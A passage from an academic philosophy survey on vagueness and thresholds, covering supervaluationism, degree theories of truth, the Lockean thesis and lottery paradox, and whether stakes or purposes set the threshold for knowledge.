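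Field's rule has some odd consequences. A person who is certain that the borderline region starts at 31 should be certain that thermometer 30 is fine enough and have a credence of 0 that 31 is. She should also have a credence of 0 that 80 is, although 31 seems a far better candidate. The rule does even worse for people who think the future is open. If there is no fact yet about how tomorrow's coin toss will land, it implies a credence of 0 in heads, when the sensible credence is surely a half. Field may be right that believing there is no fact changes how a person should divide her confidence, but lowering both credences to 0 looks too severe.

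### Wright's refusal to take either side

Wright thinks it is wrong to say that borderline sentences lack a truth value, because ordinary speakers accept both buyers' opinions about thermometer 78. If "thermometer 78 is fine enough" is not true, the buyer who approves it has made a mistake. A supervaluationist seems to hold that both disagreeing buyers are wrong, whereas an epistemicist holds that only one is.

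Wright therefore asserts neither that there is a cut-off nor that there is none. His model is intuitionism in mathematics, which holds that mathematical truth consists in the availability of a proof. Intuitionists do not assume that a statement is either true or false when they have no guarantee of finding a proof either way. Wright takes the sorites argument to disprove the tolerance principle, so he agrees that it is not the case that *no* thermometer is the last good one. In classical logic the two negatives cancel, so it follows that some thermometer is the last good one, but Wright does not accept this inference.

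Wright has offered two arguments for this restriction. One starts from the idea that people can tell a patch's colour by looking. If a patch is yellow, someone who looks at it in good light can know that it is, and if it is not yellow, she can know that too. Given the classical assumption that every patch is either yellow or not, it follows that for every patch, someone can know which. Nobody has any guarantee of that for the shades between yellow and orange, so nobody is entitled to the classical assumption. Wright no longer relies fully on this argument. It conflicts with the widespread view that nobody can ever know the answer in a borderline case. If nobody can know whether a borderline patch is yellow, the starting idea implies both that the patch is not yellow and that it is not the case that it is not yellow, which is a contradiction.

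Wright isn't convinced by the widespread view either. He imagines a man, Steady Freddy, who has normal eyesight and always calls a certain borderline shade yellow while others waver. Wright thinks it would be harsh to insist that Freddy does not know that the shade is yellow.

The other argument concerns what it takes to know that something exists. Wright proposes that people can know that some thermometer is the last good one only if it is possible to know which one it is. The sorites argument does not identify any particular thermometer as the last good one, so it does not establish that there is one.

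Wright's own example of soldiers lined up by height shows the weakness of this proposal. People know that some soldier is the first to fall below 5 feet 10, and they would still know it if nobody could ever measure the men. His requirement is reasonable for "fine enough" only if the phrase has no hidden line behind it, which is what he and Williamson disagree about. Wright has a good case that nobody has shown such a line exists. But he doesn't say whether there is one, and he thinks no answer is available.

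### Whether the borderline region has exact edges

Replacing one exact line with a region from 30 to 80 seems to create two exact lines. Thermometer 30 is the last that is definitely fine enough, and 31 is the first borderline case. Nurses would recognise that boundary no more readily than one between 74 and 75. The tolerance principle is just as tempting for "definitely fine enough", so it starts a new sorites. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness, which most philosophers regard as the main objection to supervaluationism.

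Wright raises this objection against anyone who tries to answer his complaint about the two buyers by saying that the rules of language permit either verdict in a borderline case. The rules presumably *require* a "yes" for thermometer 0, so at some point they change from requiring that answer to merely permitting it. If the change happens at an exact point, this theory too has a sharp line whose location nobody can know.

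Fine answers by repeating the construction. Suppose "acceptable" is vague too, so that the lowest acceptable cut-off could be anything from 28 to 32. "Thermometer 30 is definitely fine enough" is then true if the lowest is 30, 31 or 32 and false if it is 28 or 29, so it is neither true nor false, and there is no longer an edge at 30. Thermometer 28 is now the last that is *definitely* definitely fine enough, but Fine can blur that edge by adding another layer, and he sees no natural place to stop.

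In a finite series, however, there can be only finitely many such layers. If each added "definitely" rules out two more thermometers, the last one to qualify is number 30, then 28, then 26. After sixteen repetitions only the perfect thermometer is left, and after seventeen none is. But the perfect thermometer surely qualifies however many times we repeat "definitely". So the shrinking must stop somewhere, and wherever it stops there is an exact line between the thermometers that qualify under any number of repetitions and those that don't. Field mentions a related point from Williamson, that anyone who can repeat "definitely" can define a stronger word that means all the repetitions at once.

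Fine saw that the hierarchy leaves two options. One is to count anything that looks at all borderline as clearly borderline, which makes the edges exact at some level. The other is to accept that the range of acceptable cut-offs is itself vague, so what people's words mean is a vague fact about the world. Most supervaluationists prefer something like the second. They say that "from 30 to 80" was a simplification, and that a theory of vague language may use vague words.

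This reply is consistent, but a theory that uses a vague word, "acceptable", to describe the change from good thermometers to borderline ones cannot also explain how a change can lack an exact edge. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* presents this as a serious difficulty for Keefe's version of the theory. Field's point about definitions makes it less damaging, because someone who never expected to define "definitely" precisely loses little by finding it vague. Field uses the label "borderline positive" for cases such as thermometer 30, which is clearly not a definite case of "too coarse" but may be neither definitely good nor definitely borderline.

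Fine remarks that people's intuitions fail after two or three layers, and that they see a blurred boundary with no clear boundaries to the blur. This fairly describes what one sees along the thermometer series, and it counts against the hierarchy as much as against exact edges. Fine has since changed his mind about the theory as a whole, and now favours an approach on which vagueness concerns how a word applies across a whole range of cases, not how it applies to any single one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2020 work challenges the possibility of a borderline case.

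### Belief without an exact threshold

Suppose that believing a claim means having a high enough credence in it, and that the acceptable thresholds run from 0.90 to 0.97. A woman believes that the museum is open if her credence is 0.99, and does not if it is 0.80. If it is 0.93, there is no fact about whether she believes it. If the Lockean thesis is true and its threshold is equally vague, there may also be no fact about whether she *ought* to believe it. If two historians agree on exactly how strongly some documents support a claim but disagree about whether the support is enough for belief, there may be no further fact for them to discover.

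Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, argues that appealing to vagueness does not save the view that belief begins at some credence below 1. Following Robert Stalnaker, he objects that any such threshold is arbitrary, because the difference between believing something and not believing it is important, while the difference between two neighbouring credences is not. On an epistemic theory of vagueness, there is still an exact number at which belief begins. On a supervaluationist theory, no particular number is definitely the threshold, but it is still true that some number is, and he thinks that claim is false. He thinks only a theory with degrees of truth might avoid the problem, and he expects such theories to fail for other reasons.

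Richard Foley, who defends the Lockean thesis, had an easier answer, which Shaffer (2018) quotes with approval. The difficulty of finding a precise threshold, he writes, only illustrates "the vagueness of belief talk". Any exact height for "tall" would be arbitrary too, and nobody infers from this that being tall has nothing to do with height. If Weatherson's objection worked, it would apply to nearly every word that depends on a scale. Lee's *On the Arbitrariness Objection to the Threshold View* (2017) also defends the threshold view, restating it to allow a fuzzy boundary without depending on a disputed theory of vagueness.

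Weatherson can answer that belief matters in a way that tallness does not. Someone who believes that the museum is open sets out for it, while someone who doesn't believe it calls first. But people who are unsure whether they believe something often do something in between, such as setting out and calling on the way. So the comparison with "tall" is stronger than he allows, and the arbitrariness objection does not show that belief needs a sharp threshold.

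Two philosophers avoid the objection by setting the threshold at 1. This also avoids the lottery paradox, in which a high credence that each ticket will lose seems to conflict with the knowledge that one will win. Dylan Dodd argues that to believe something is to represent it as being so, and that a representation rules out the opposite. For example, a map of Europe that puts Amsterdam north-east of Paris rules out Amsterdam being to the west. Keefe replies that this is true of what the map shows but not of the mapmaker's confidence. A mapmaker might draw a map to test a guess about where places are, and tear it up when it leads to absurd results. Likewise, the content of a belief rules out the opposite, but a person can hold the belief while thinking that the opposite has some chance of being true.

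On Roger Clarke's account, certainty is common because a person's credence depends on which possibilities she takes seriously at the time. If she ignores every possibility in which Strasbourg is not in France, she has credence 1 that it is in France and therefore believes it. If somebody then invites her to bet everything she owns on it, she starts to take remote possibilities seriously, so her credence falls below 1 and she no longer believes it.

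Keefe objects that even at noon this woman would not consider risking everything she owns to win a pound a fair bet. Her disposition to reject the bet is part of how confident she is at noon, whether or not anyone offers it. Doubt also doesn't always come from noticing new possibilities. An optimist and a pessimist may have the same unlikely disaster in mind, but only the pessimist dwells on it. A careful author may become more confident of a claim by working through the ways it could be false.

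Keefe's most telling objection is that it is vague which possibilities a person "takes seriously". They must include some that she has in mind only implicitly, because at any moment she is consciously thinking about very few, and the implicit ones shade gradually into possibilities that would never occur to her. So Clarke's sharp difference between having some doubt and having none depends on a vague distinction, and setting the threshold at 1 does not make belief precise.

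She concludes that some states of mind are borderline cases of belief, which she calls vague beliefs. Little of what people use beliefs for requires certainty. People act on their beliefs, reason from them, and believe what they see, while allowing that they could be wrong. Since she leaves the sorites paradox for belief to theories such as supervaluationism, her account has their difficulty with exact boundaries.

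Some beliefs are vague for reasons other than how confident the person is. In one case she takes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a person sincerely rejects a prejudiced claim but keeps acting as though it were true. Because his words and actions conflict, there may be no answer to whether he believes the claim, and measuring his confidence more exactly would not supply one.

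## The view that degrees should replace the line

Supervaluationists say there is no fact about whether thermometer 50 is fine enough. Other philosophers think the right answer is a number. Some, including Dorothy Edgington and Nicholas Smith, use degrees of truth, so that "thermometer 50 is fine enough" might be 0.6 true. Others, such as Richard Jeffrey, use degrees of confidence, or credences. They think credences can do everything people expect belief to do, so nobody needs a threshold for belief.

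These proposals are independent. If a nurse knows exactly how accurate thermometer 50 is, she has nothing left to be unsure of, but "this one is fine enough" may still be only partly true. If she picks blindly from a box containing only thermometers 0 and 500, the sentence is completely true or completely false, and only her credence is in between.

### Truth that falls a little at each step

Smith (2008) argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that an accurate theory of vagueness must allow truth to come in degrees. Fermüller (2010), in a review with the same title, explains the principle behind this, which Smith calls closeness. If two thermometers are very similar in accuracy, then the sentences calling them accurate enough must be very similar in how true they are. The stronger tolerance principle requires the two sentences to have exactly the same truth value. Along a series of slightly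 less accurate thermometers, closeness permits a tiny drop in truth at each step, and enough of these drops lead from truth to falsity. Smith thinks the truth of closeness explains why people often act as if they believed the tolerance principle.

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains Edgington's account of how small departures from clear truth add up in an argument. Edgington calls a sentence's closeness to clear truth its verity, and 1 minus the verity its unverity. In a valid argument, the unverity of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the unverities of the premises. Ten premises, each with a verity of 0.9, can therefore lead to a conclusion with a verity of 0.

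Suppose verity falls evenly from 1 for thermometer 0 to 0 for thermometer 500, so that each thermometer scores 0.002 less than the one before. The conditional "if thermometer n is fine enough, then so is n + 1" rules out n being fine enough while n + 1 is not. That combination has a verity of 0.002, the size of the drop, so the conditional has a verity of 0.998. After ten steps the shortfalls add up to 0.02, and "thermometer 10 is fine enough" has a verity of 0.98. After 500 steps they add up to 500 × 0.002 = 1, which allows the conclusion to be completely false. Every premise is true or nearly true and the reasoning is valid, but the argument uses too many premises. Edgington's example of a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make has the same structure.

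An even fall is unrealistic, because it makes "thermometer 100 is fine enough" 0.8 true. We can instead use the 51 acceptable cut-offs from the last section, which ran from 30 to 80, and let a sentence's degree of truth be the share of those cut-offs on which it is true. "Thermometer 50 is fine enough" is then true to degree 31/51, or about 0.61. The 51 conditionals that each fail on one cut-off are now each about 0.02 short of fully true, and these shortfalls still add up to 1.

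Smith calculates the values of complex sentences differently. On his rules, "A and B" has the lower of the two values, "A or B" has the higher, "not A" has 1 minus the value of A, and "if A then B" means "not A or B".

| Sentence | Edgington's rules | Smith's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 50 is fine enough | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Thermometer 60 is fine enough and 50 is not | 0 | 0.39 |
| Thermometer 50 is fine enough and it is not | 0 | 0.39 |
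| If thermometer 55 is fine enough, so is 56 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| For every n, if n is fine enough, so is n + 1 | 0 | 0.49 |

Edgington's rules do better with the second sentence, which is clearly false. She multiplies the value of one half by the value the other half would have if we decided to count the first as definitely true. If we count 60 as fine enough, we must count 50 as fine enough too, so the half that denies this gets 0, and so does the whole sentence. This answers Fine's objection about the pink and red blob, which still counts against Smith's rules.

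The contradiction in the third row causes Smith more trouble. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the same book, points out that for Smith a person's confidence in a sentence should match the degree of truth she expects it to have. Someone who knows that a claim is exactly half true should then be 0.5 confident in the contradiction that joins the claim to its negation. But to keep every classically valid argument, Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least half true whenever its premises are more than half true. Contradictions are never more than half true, so in his logic anything follows from them, even when a person should be 0.5 confident in them. Williams concludes that this logic no longer guides what people should believe. He prefers degrees based on the share of acceptable cut-offs that make a sentence true, which give every contradiction a value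 of 0.

### Why the general principle still seems true

Edgington's arithmetic resembles a well-known account of confidence, which explains how a careful author can believe every statement in her book but admit in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. If she is slightly unsure of each statement, her doubts add up, and she is right to doubt that they are all true. Keefe accepts this account of the author but denies that vagueness works in the same way. The author doubts that all her statements are true, whereas people who look along the thermometer series believe each conditional and also the generalisation that a hundredth of a degree never makes the difference. On Edgington's rules, that generalisation has verity 0, so being nearly true can't be why it seems true.

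Edgington replies that the long version of the sorites, with its separate conditionals, is the basic one. Keefe finds this implausible as an account of what people believe. Hardly anyone has thought about thermometers 237 and 238 in particular. People accept the conditional about them because they already think such a small difference cannot matter. This objection is strong, because the arithmetic shows how a valid argument can lead from near-truths to a falsehood but does not explain why people believe the principle behind the argument.

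Other degree theorists use rules that make each borderline conditional about 0.98 true and a generalisation as true as its least true instance. The general principle is then about 0.98 true, which would explain why it is so attractive. But two premises, one true and the other nearly true, then lead to a false conclusion, so even short arguments become unreliable.

### Exact degrees and the edge of full truth

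A buyer who thinks it absurd that "fine enough" stops applying at exactly thermometer 74 may find it just as absurd that thermometer 46 is fine enough to degree 0.712. A degree theorist seems to replace one arbitrary cut-off with hundreds of arbitrary values. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the phrase "artificial precision" to Susan Haack's 1979 criticism of fuzzy logic, in which truth values can be any number from 0 to 1. The problem arguably affects every theory that uses such numbers.

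Smith answers that no single assignment of degrees is the correct one. People's use of "fine enough" leaves many assignments acceptable, so thermometer 46 may score 0.712 on one and 0.65 on another. He separates two complaints about sharp lines. Having many acceptable assignments deals with the complaint that nothing seems to settle where the line is, and having degrees deals with the complaint that the change from true to false is too sudden, which he calls a jolt. Fermüller considers the claim that many assignments are acceptable just as essential to Smith's theory as closeness.

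The answer is consistent, but it takes the idea of many acceptable interpretations from supervaluationists, who use it without degrees of truth. Smith therefore needs the jolt to justify adding degrees, and that justification is weaker if the share of acceptable cut-offs that each case meets already falls gradually along the series.

It would also help to know where the numbers come from. Edgington does not say, but Decock and Douven (2017) derive her verities from the way concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space. They argue that verities understood this way plausibly obey the laws of probability. Philosophers still disagree about what verities measure. Edgington denies that they are new truth values, but *Verities and truth-values* argues that her reasons depend on a particular, non-semantic conception of truth. Keefe asks why the conclusion of the sorites is false if what decreases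 along the series isn't truth.

A more drastic solution is to drop the fine scale. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, argue that three values are enough. Smith had ruled this out, arguing that no third value can be very close to both truth and falsity. They reply that grey, understood as the whole range of shades between black and white, is very close to both black and white. Their middle value covers the cases in which speakers may answer either way. Speakers can then call both the last clearly good thermometer and the first borderline one "fine enough", so there is no abrupt change between them. This fits the ordinary practice of accepting both buyers' opinions about a marginal thermometer. The three-valued account can also keep the tolerance principle, but it must give up the assumption that a chain of valid steps is always valid.

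Degree theories also have a line between full and partial truth. If degrees are shares of the 51 cut-offs, "fine enough" is completely true of thermometer 30 and only 0.98 true of 31. *True, Truer, Truest* shows why a degree theorist should not treat everything below full truth as false. Many premises of a sorites argument would then be false, including 51 in the thermometer series, and it was already hard to accept that even one was.

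Smith can reply that the drop from 1 to 0.98 is no bigger than the next one, and that its position varies between acceptable assignments. If degrees of truth fell evenly, the line would come immediately after the perfect thermometer. But then it would not be completely true that a thermometer accurate to a hundredth of a degree is accurate enough, and no nurse would accept that. So the line between full and partial truth remains, and nobody can say where it is. It matters less than a line between truth and falsity, because the degree of truth changes so little there.

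### Confidence without belief

According to Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, Jeffrey complained that the Lockean thesis lets people throw away good information. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.95, and a forager has a credence of 0.96 that one mushroom is safe and 0.999 that another is. She believes both are safe, but she thinks the first is forty times as likely to poison her. If she keeps the numbers and drops the word "believes", she loses nothing, and she no longer has to justify a threshold of 0.95 rather than 0.949.

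Exact credences can look as artificial as exact degrees of truth. One reply is that a credence may be a range. Wheeler describes someone who repeatedly draws 100 balls from an urn, always gets between 80 and 90 red ones, and concludes that the proportion of red balls is between 0.8 and 0.9. A range describes many people's evidence better than a single number, though its ends are as exact as any number.

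The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, gives another reason to drop belief. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If the threshold for rational belief is 0.999, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If rational belief is also closed under logic, meaning that a person should believe whatever follows from her beliefs, she should believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But that has a probability of 0, so by the Lockean thesis she should not believe it.

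The lottery paradox is no difficulty for a probabilist who has dropped the notion of all-or-nothing belief. Her credence is 0.999 that any given ticket will lose and 0 that they all will, and the two are consistent. Everyone else has to give up a principle. Kyburg gave up closure, while most later writers have given up the Lockean thesis.

### The lottery as a sorites

Lissia (2022) argues in *Cut-off points for the rational believer* that the lottery paradox is a sorites about rational belief, whereas Edgington had claimed only that the two have a similar structure. Lissia rewrites "ticket 3 will lose" as "if the winner is not among the first two tickets, then it is not among the first three". The two sentences are equivalent, because each is false only if ticket 3 wins. Rewriting all 1,000 sentences this way gives a chain of conditionals, each with a probability of 0.999. The chain starts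 from the certainty that the winner is not in an empty set of tickets and ends with the absurd claim that the winner is not among the 1,000 tickets. Anyone who refuses to believe that a particular ticket will lose is therefore refusing to believe one of the conditionals in a sorites, which Lissia calls accepting a cut-off point.

She then replaces the tickets with grains of sand, and thermometers serve equally well. Suppose a buyer is certain that thermometer 0 is fine enough and 500 is not, and spreads her credence evenly over the 500 places where the line could fall. She has a credence of 0.002 in each place and so 0.998 in each conditional. These are the figures from Edgington's even fall, but here they measure uncertainty about where the line is and not a shortage of truth. With a threshold of 0.998 or lower, the buyer should believe all 500 conditionals. Lissia thinks the tickets and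 the heap need the same solution, and finds three options:

- *Keep a threshold below 1.* Closure then fails. The buyer may believe every conditional without believing what follows from them.
- *Set the threshold at 1.* Closure survives, but there is at least one conditional that the buyer should not believe, so there is a cut-off.
- *Reject the Lockean thesis altogether.* A person might instead believe only what is true, or only what she knows. This also preserves closure at the cost of a cut-off.

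Giving up the Lockean thesis looks harmless when it means suspending judgement about lottery tickets, but worse when it means suspending judgement about whether one grain can turn something into a heap. A threshold below 1 does not remove every cut-off. With a threshold of 0.999, a person should believe that the winner is not ticket 1 but should not believe that it is neither ticket 1 nor ticket 2, since that has a probability of only 0.998. Lissia says that avoiding cut-offs in this version of the argument too would require giving up *modus ponens* and revising the usual rules for rational belief. She presents this as difficult but not impossible.

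Some philosophers would treat tickets and heaps differently, because they think purely statistical evidence can never justify a belief. Lissia answers that the Lockean thesis and closure conflict whatever the evidence is. She is right about that, but "cut-off" makes some of the consequences sound worse than they are. If the threshold is 1 and the buyer's credence is spread evenly over the line's possible positions, the buyer withholds belief from all 500 conditionals and so doesn't single out any pair of thermometers. Lissia also assumes that the buyer's credences about the line's position add up to 1, which Field would reject for a buyer who thinks there is no fact about it.

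How often closure fails depends on how a person's credence is distributed. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) consider a finite number of possibilities, all with nonzero probability. They call it a step when one possibility is more probable than all the less probable ones combined, and there is at least one less probable one. They prove that some threshold between 0.5 and 1 gives a person a closed set of beliefs that goes beyond what she is certain of if and only if there is a step.

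Their numerical example can be applied to a lost key. A man gives a probability of 0.6 to the key being in his coat, 0.3 to his bag, and 0.05 each to the car and the garden. There is a step at the bag, since 0.3 is more than 0.05 + 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, he believes that the key is in the coat or the bag, along with everything that follows from this, and nothing else. A stricter threshold of 0.95 does worse, because he then believes that the key is not in the car and that it is not in the garden, but he does not believe that it is in neither place, which has a probability of only 0.9.

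In a fair lottery every ticket has the same chance, so there is no step. Closure holds only if the threshold is above 0.999, and then a person can believe only what she is certain of. The same is true of the buyer who spreads her credence evenly along the thermometer series. Flaminio and colleagues also show that if a person's strongest belief leaves n possibilities open, her credence in it must be greater than n/(n + 1). A belief that leaves 100 possibilities open therefore needs a credence above 0.99. So the Lockean thesis and closure can both hold when a few possibilities are much more probable than the rest, but not in the even distributions found in lotteries and sorites arguments.

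### Choices that are still yes or no

A nurse may be only 0.61 confident that a thermometer is accurate, but she must either use it or fetch another. A probabilist can reply that she needs no beliefs to make this choice, so she never has to ask whether a credence is high enough for belief. She can use her credences, and how bad each possible error would be, to work out how well each option is likely to turn out, and then take the better one.

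Degrees of truth are less help to her. If she already knows the thermometer's accuracy, learning that "it is fine enough" is 0.61 true won't help her predict what will happen to her patients. She would do better to ignore that number and think about the thermometer's half-degree error.

Wheeler doubts that credence can replace belief completely. Before assigning any probabilities, a person has to settle which possibilities there are, and that judgement is yes or no. A man who has lost his key and divides his credence between four places assumes that the key is in one of them. A probabilist might add a fifth possibility, "somewhere else", but would still take some list for granted.

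Wheeler therefore keeps belief, and treats it as a disposition to act as if a claim were true in a certain range of choices. He compares a lottery ticket with a table leg measured at 71 centimetres, give or take 0.03. Suppose the ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and there is the same chance that the leg's true length is outside that range. Most people keep the ticket until the draw, but a carpenter goes ahead and builds the table, since nobody will ever announce the leg's true length. No threshold on credence alone can separate the two cases, so they count against the Lockean thesis. They also count against dropping belief, because the carpenter treats the length as settled and gets on with other work. A probabilist can call this a convenient shortcut, but the carpenter still needs a way to tell when a measurement is certain enough to stop checking.

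## The view that purposes and stakes set the line

A carpenter can stop measuring a table leg once any remaining error is too small to make the table wobble, but a watchmaker would need a more precise measurement. How precise a measurement must be seems to depend on its purpose, so that "precise enough" is short for "precise enough for the job". Some philosophers extend this idea to belief and knowledge, where it has to answer an objection that theories of vagueness do not address.

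### The threshold problem for knowledge

Most philosophers today are fallibilists, who hold that a person can know something on evidence that does not guarantee it. The philosopher Laurence BonJour thinks they should explain how strong the evidence must be. A probability of 51 per cent is plainly too low, but his textbook chapter *The Concept of Knowledge* considers 80, 90, 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent and finds no basis for choosing among them.

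BonJour (2016), in *O mito do conhecimento*, the Portuguese version of "The Myth of Knowledge", explains why he thinks no answer is possible. Suppose a person is trying to find out something important. Every gain in justification makes her belief more likely to be true, and conclusive justification would be best. According to the fallibilist, one of these gains turns her belief into knowledge, which most philosophers regard as far more valuable than merely probable belief. But the next gain is worth just as much to her, and she has as much reason as before to keep inquiring. BonJour calls this supposed turning point the "magic" level. He adds that knowledge at such a level would be of little use in reasoning because closure fails for it, as in the lottery paradox. She could know each of two claims without knowing their conjunction.

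BonJour tentatively concludes that knowledge requires conclusive justification. When people say they "know" something on weaker evidence, they mean that they are close enough to certainty for the purpose at hand. The drawback is that, on this view, hardly anybody knows anything about the world outside their own mind.

Stephen Hetherington has proposed that knowledge comes in grades, the lowest being true belief with no justification, so there is no boundary to find. But this implies that a quiz contestant who hits on the right answer by luck knows it, however poorly. Hetherington has also suggested that we can know the boundary roughly. Someone who is sure that 0.9 is enough and that 0.3 is too little knows that the boundary lies between them, but this leaves more than half of the scale open.

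Michael Hannon, who defends fallibilism, thinks BonJour's problem is different from the sorites. Nobody has to give an exact threshold for knowledge, any more than an exact number of hairs for baldness, but a fallibilist should be able to say roughly where the threshold is, more precisely than "high", and why it is there. Immerman, in *The Threshold Problem, the Cluster Account, and the Significance of Knowledge*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary proposal that knowledge requires a method that is right 72.4 per cent of the time. Replacing that figure with a vague region from 71.3 to 75.9 per cent doesn't help, because there is still no reason to care about that region more than any other. With baldness there is a reason, since the difference between no hairs and 10,000 matters more to people than the difference between 170,000 and 180,000.

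We can ask what puts the line in a particular region and whether that region has a sharp edge. A supervaluationist who says that the acceptable thresholds for belief run from 0.90 to 0.97 has answered the second question but has not explained why they don't run from 0.70 to 0.77. Purposes are the most promising explanation of why the line falls where it does.

### A line set by costs

Suppose a man is wondering whether to drink some milk that may have gone off. Let A be the cost of acting on the claim that it is good if the claim is false, and B the cost of ignoring the claim if it is true. If p is the probability that the milk is good, drinking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and pouring it away has an expected cost of pB. He should drink it when

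(1 − p)A < pB, which is the same as p > A/(A + B).

If a night of sickness is nine times as bad as wasting good milk, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the milk is for a baby and the ratio is 99 to 1, the threshold is 0.99. The threshold depends only on the ratio, so neither number is arbitrary once the ratio is given.

The stakes are rarely so definite. If any number from 7 to 12 is an acceptable answer to how many times worse the sickness is, the threshold can be anywhere from 7/8 to 12/13 (roughly 0.875 to 0.923). The threshold is therefore vague, and because it is also vague which ratios are acceptable, this range has no exact ends. The rule explains why the line is near 0.9, but the question of its edge is one for theories of vagueness.

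The rule also explains why the exact position of the threshold hardly matters to the man. At a probability of 0.9, drinking the milk and pouring it away have the same expected loss. At 0.89, the expected loss is 0.99 for drinking and 0.89 for pouring away, so if he sets the threshold slightly too low and drinks, he loses on average an extra tenth of the value of the milk. Only his action changes abruptly at the threshold. The rule is therefore a good account of when to act, but it doesn't capture the exalted state that BonJour has in mind, because reaching that state was meant to matter a great deal.

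Usually he can also check the milk first. Suppose sniffing it always gives the right answer but is a nuisance, equal to a loss of 0.3 on the same scale. Drinking without sniffing is then best only when (1 − p) × 9 is less than 0.3, or when p is above about 0.97. Pouring the milk away unsniffed is best only when p is below 0.3. In between, he should sniff. By the same reasoning, the carpenter should stop measuring once the burden of another measurement would outweigh the errors it could be expected to prevent.

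The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements as part of their work, for instance when they choose an error rate for a statistical test. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

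Richard Jeffrey, who wanted to replace belief with credence, replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences of error. Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence doesn't mean accepting a hypothesis about it, which seems right. Still, Wheeler's doubt about replacing belief with credence applies here too, since a chemist who reports a probability has already assumed that the balance was accurate enough. Jeffrey's other point is a bigger problem for Rudner. One published result can serve many purposes, including some that its author never thought of, and no single threshold suits them all because an error would have different consequences for each.

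### Knowledge that depends on what is at stake

*The Concept of Knowledge* describes a man who is willing to say he knows that the pills in a bottle are ibuprofen, until he learns that someone allergic to aspirin wants to take them. Several philosophers think that in such cases the stakes really change what a person knows. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that anyone who knows a claim has enough justification to act on it, whatever the action. Jason Stanley, in work with John Hawthorne, limits this principle to choices that depend on the claim.

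Suppose two women read the same faded label and each has a probability of 0.95 that the pills are ibuprofen. For the first, taking aspirin by mistake would be only twice as bad as going without a painkiller, so her threshold is about 0.67. The second is allergic to aspirin, and for her the mistake would be 99 times as bad, so her threshold is 0.99. On these accounts, the first can know what is in the bottle while the second does not, although they have the same evidence. Philosophers call this view impurism. Purism is the view that practical matters make no difference to knowledge. People's readiness to withdraw their claims supports impurism less than it seems to, because BonJour can explain it too. He thinks people who withdraw a claim never met the standard for knowledge and have now noticed.

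In *Impurism, practical reasoning, and the threshold problem* (2014), Jessica Brown distinguishes two ways of using the idea to solve the threshold problem. On the "unity approach", the most important decision a person faces sets the threshold for everything she knows. While the allergic woman is holding the bottle, she would then need a probability of 0.99 to know where she parked. On the "relevance approach", only decisions that a claim bears on affect the threshold for knowing it. But no decision depends on how many grains of sand are in a particular bucket, so nothing seems to set the threshold for knowing that, and a careless estimate that happened to be right might count as knowledge. Brown rejects both approaches.

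A thought experiment by Baron Reed, which Immerman discusses, is a problem for any account that ties knowledge to a person's own stakes. A quiz contestant gets a jelly bean for a right answer and a very painful electric shock for a wrong one, and she may skip any question. She clearly remembers learning that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. If the shock is 999 times as bad as missing a jelly bean, she should answer only if her probability of being right is above 0.999, so it may well be wise to skip. Yet it seems absurd to say that she therefore no longer knows the date. This threshold is right for deciding whether to answer, but it is a mistake to use it to decide whether she knows the answer.

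Hannon also ties knowledge to purposes, but to the community's purposes. He thinks people call someone a knower mainly to identify a reliable source of information. Since an informant can't foresee who will rely on her, she needs to be reliable enough for the decisions that members of the community typically face. The quiz contestant meets that standard whatever the shock would do to her. The standard also covers idle questions, because a claim about sand in a bucket resembles claims that people often need to get right. It can vary with the subject matter, though, and Hannon uses this to deny that people know their lottery tickets will lose.

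Hannon (2018), in *Why purists should be infallibilists*, goes further and argues that the best explanation of how people can know things on inconclusive evidence relies on practical needs. Anyone who denies that knowledge depends on practical matters should then side with BonJour. Lossau, in *Knowledge as a Social Kind*, holds a related view that knowledge is a social kind, like money, and serves as a quality standard for sharing and storing information. A communal standard is a better answer than private stakes, and it explains why the threshold is lower than certainty and well above a half. But it doesn't produce a number, because the stakes of people's typical decisions vary widely and the community has never chosen among the many ways of combining them.

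Immerman doubts that any single purpose could set the line. People have tied knowledge to having enough evidence to act, to assert something, to stop inquiring, or to serve as an informant, but evidence can be enough for one of these purposes and not for another. A woman with little at stake in whether the bank is open tomorrow may have enough evidence to put off her own visit, but not enough to assure a stranger desperate for cash that it will be open. If each purpose matters a little, it is hard to see why one of them should mark the difference between knowledge and ignorance. If knowledge required enough evidence for all of them, people would know very little, as the quiz shows.

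His solution is a "cluster account". In a toy version, knowledge is true belief with any seven of ten such properties. Suppose a friend is walking towards you. First you have enough evidence to wave, shortly afterwards enough to tell your companion who it is, and soon after that no remaining reason for doubt. You come to know who it is around when you gain several of these properties in quick succession. If the properties usually arrive together, there is a natural place to draw the line, and calling someone a knower conveys a lot about them. Immerman suggests that the right number to require is whichever makes the word most informative. The word would rarely apply if it required all ten, and would tell us almost nothing about a person if it required only one.

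This account explains better than the others why people would have a word for knowledge. But having "enough evidence to act" is itself a matter of being above a threshold, so the account must say how much is enough for each of the ten properties before it can say how much is enough for knowledge. It also depends on the properties appearing at about the same time. They probably do for the friend on the pavement, but there may be enough evidence to act on a scientific hypothesis years before there is enough to stop inquiring.

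### Losing knowledge one marble at a time

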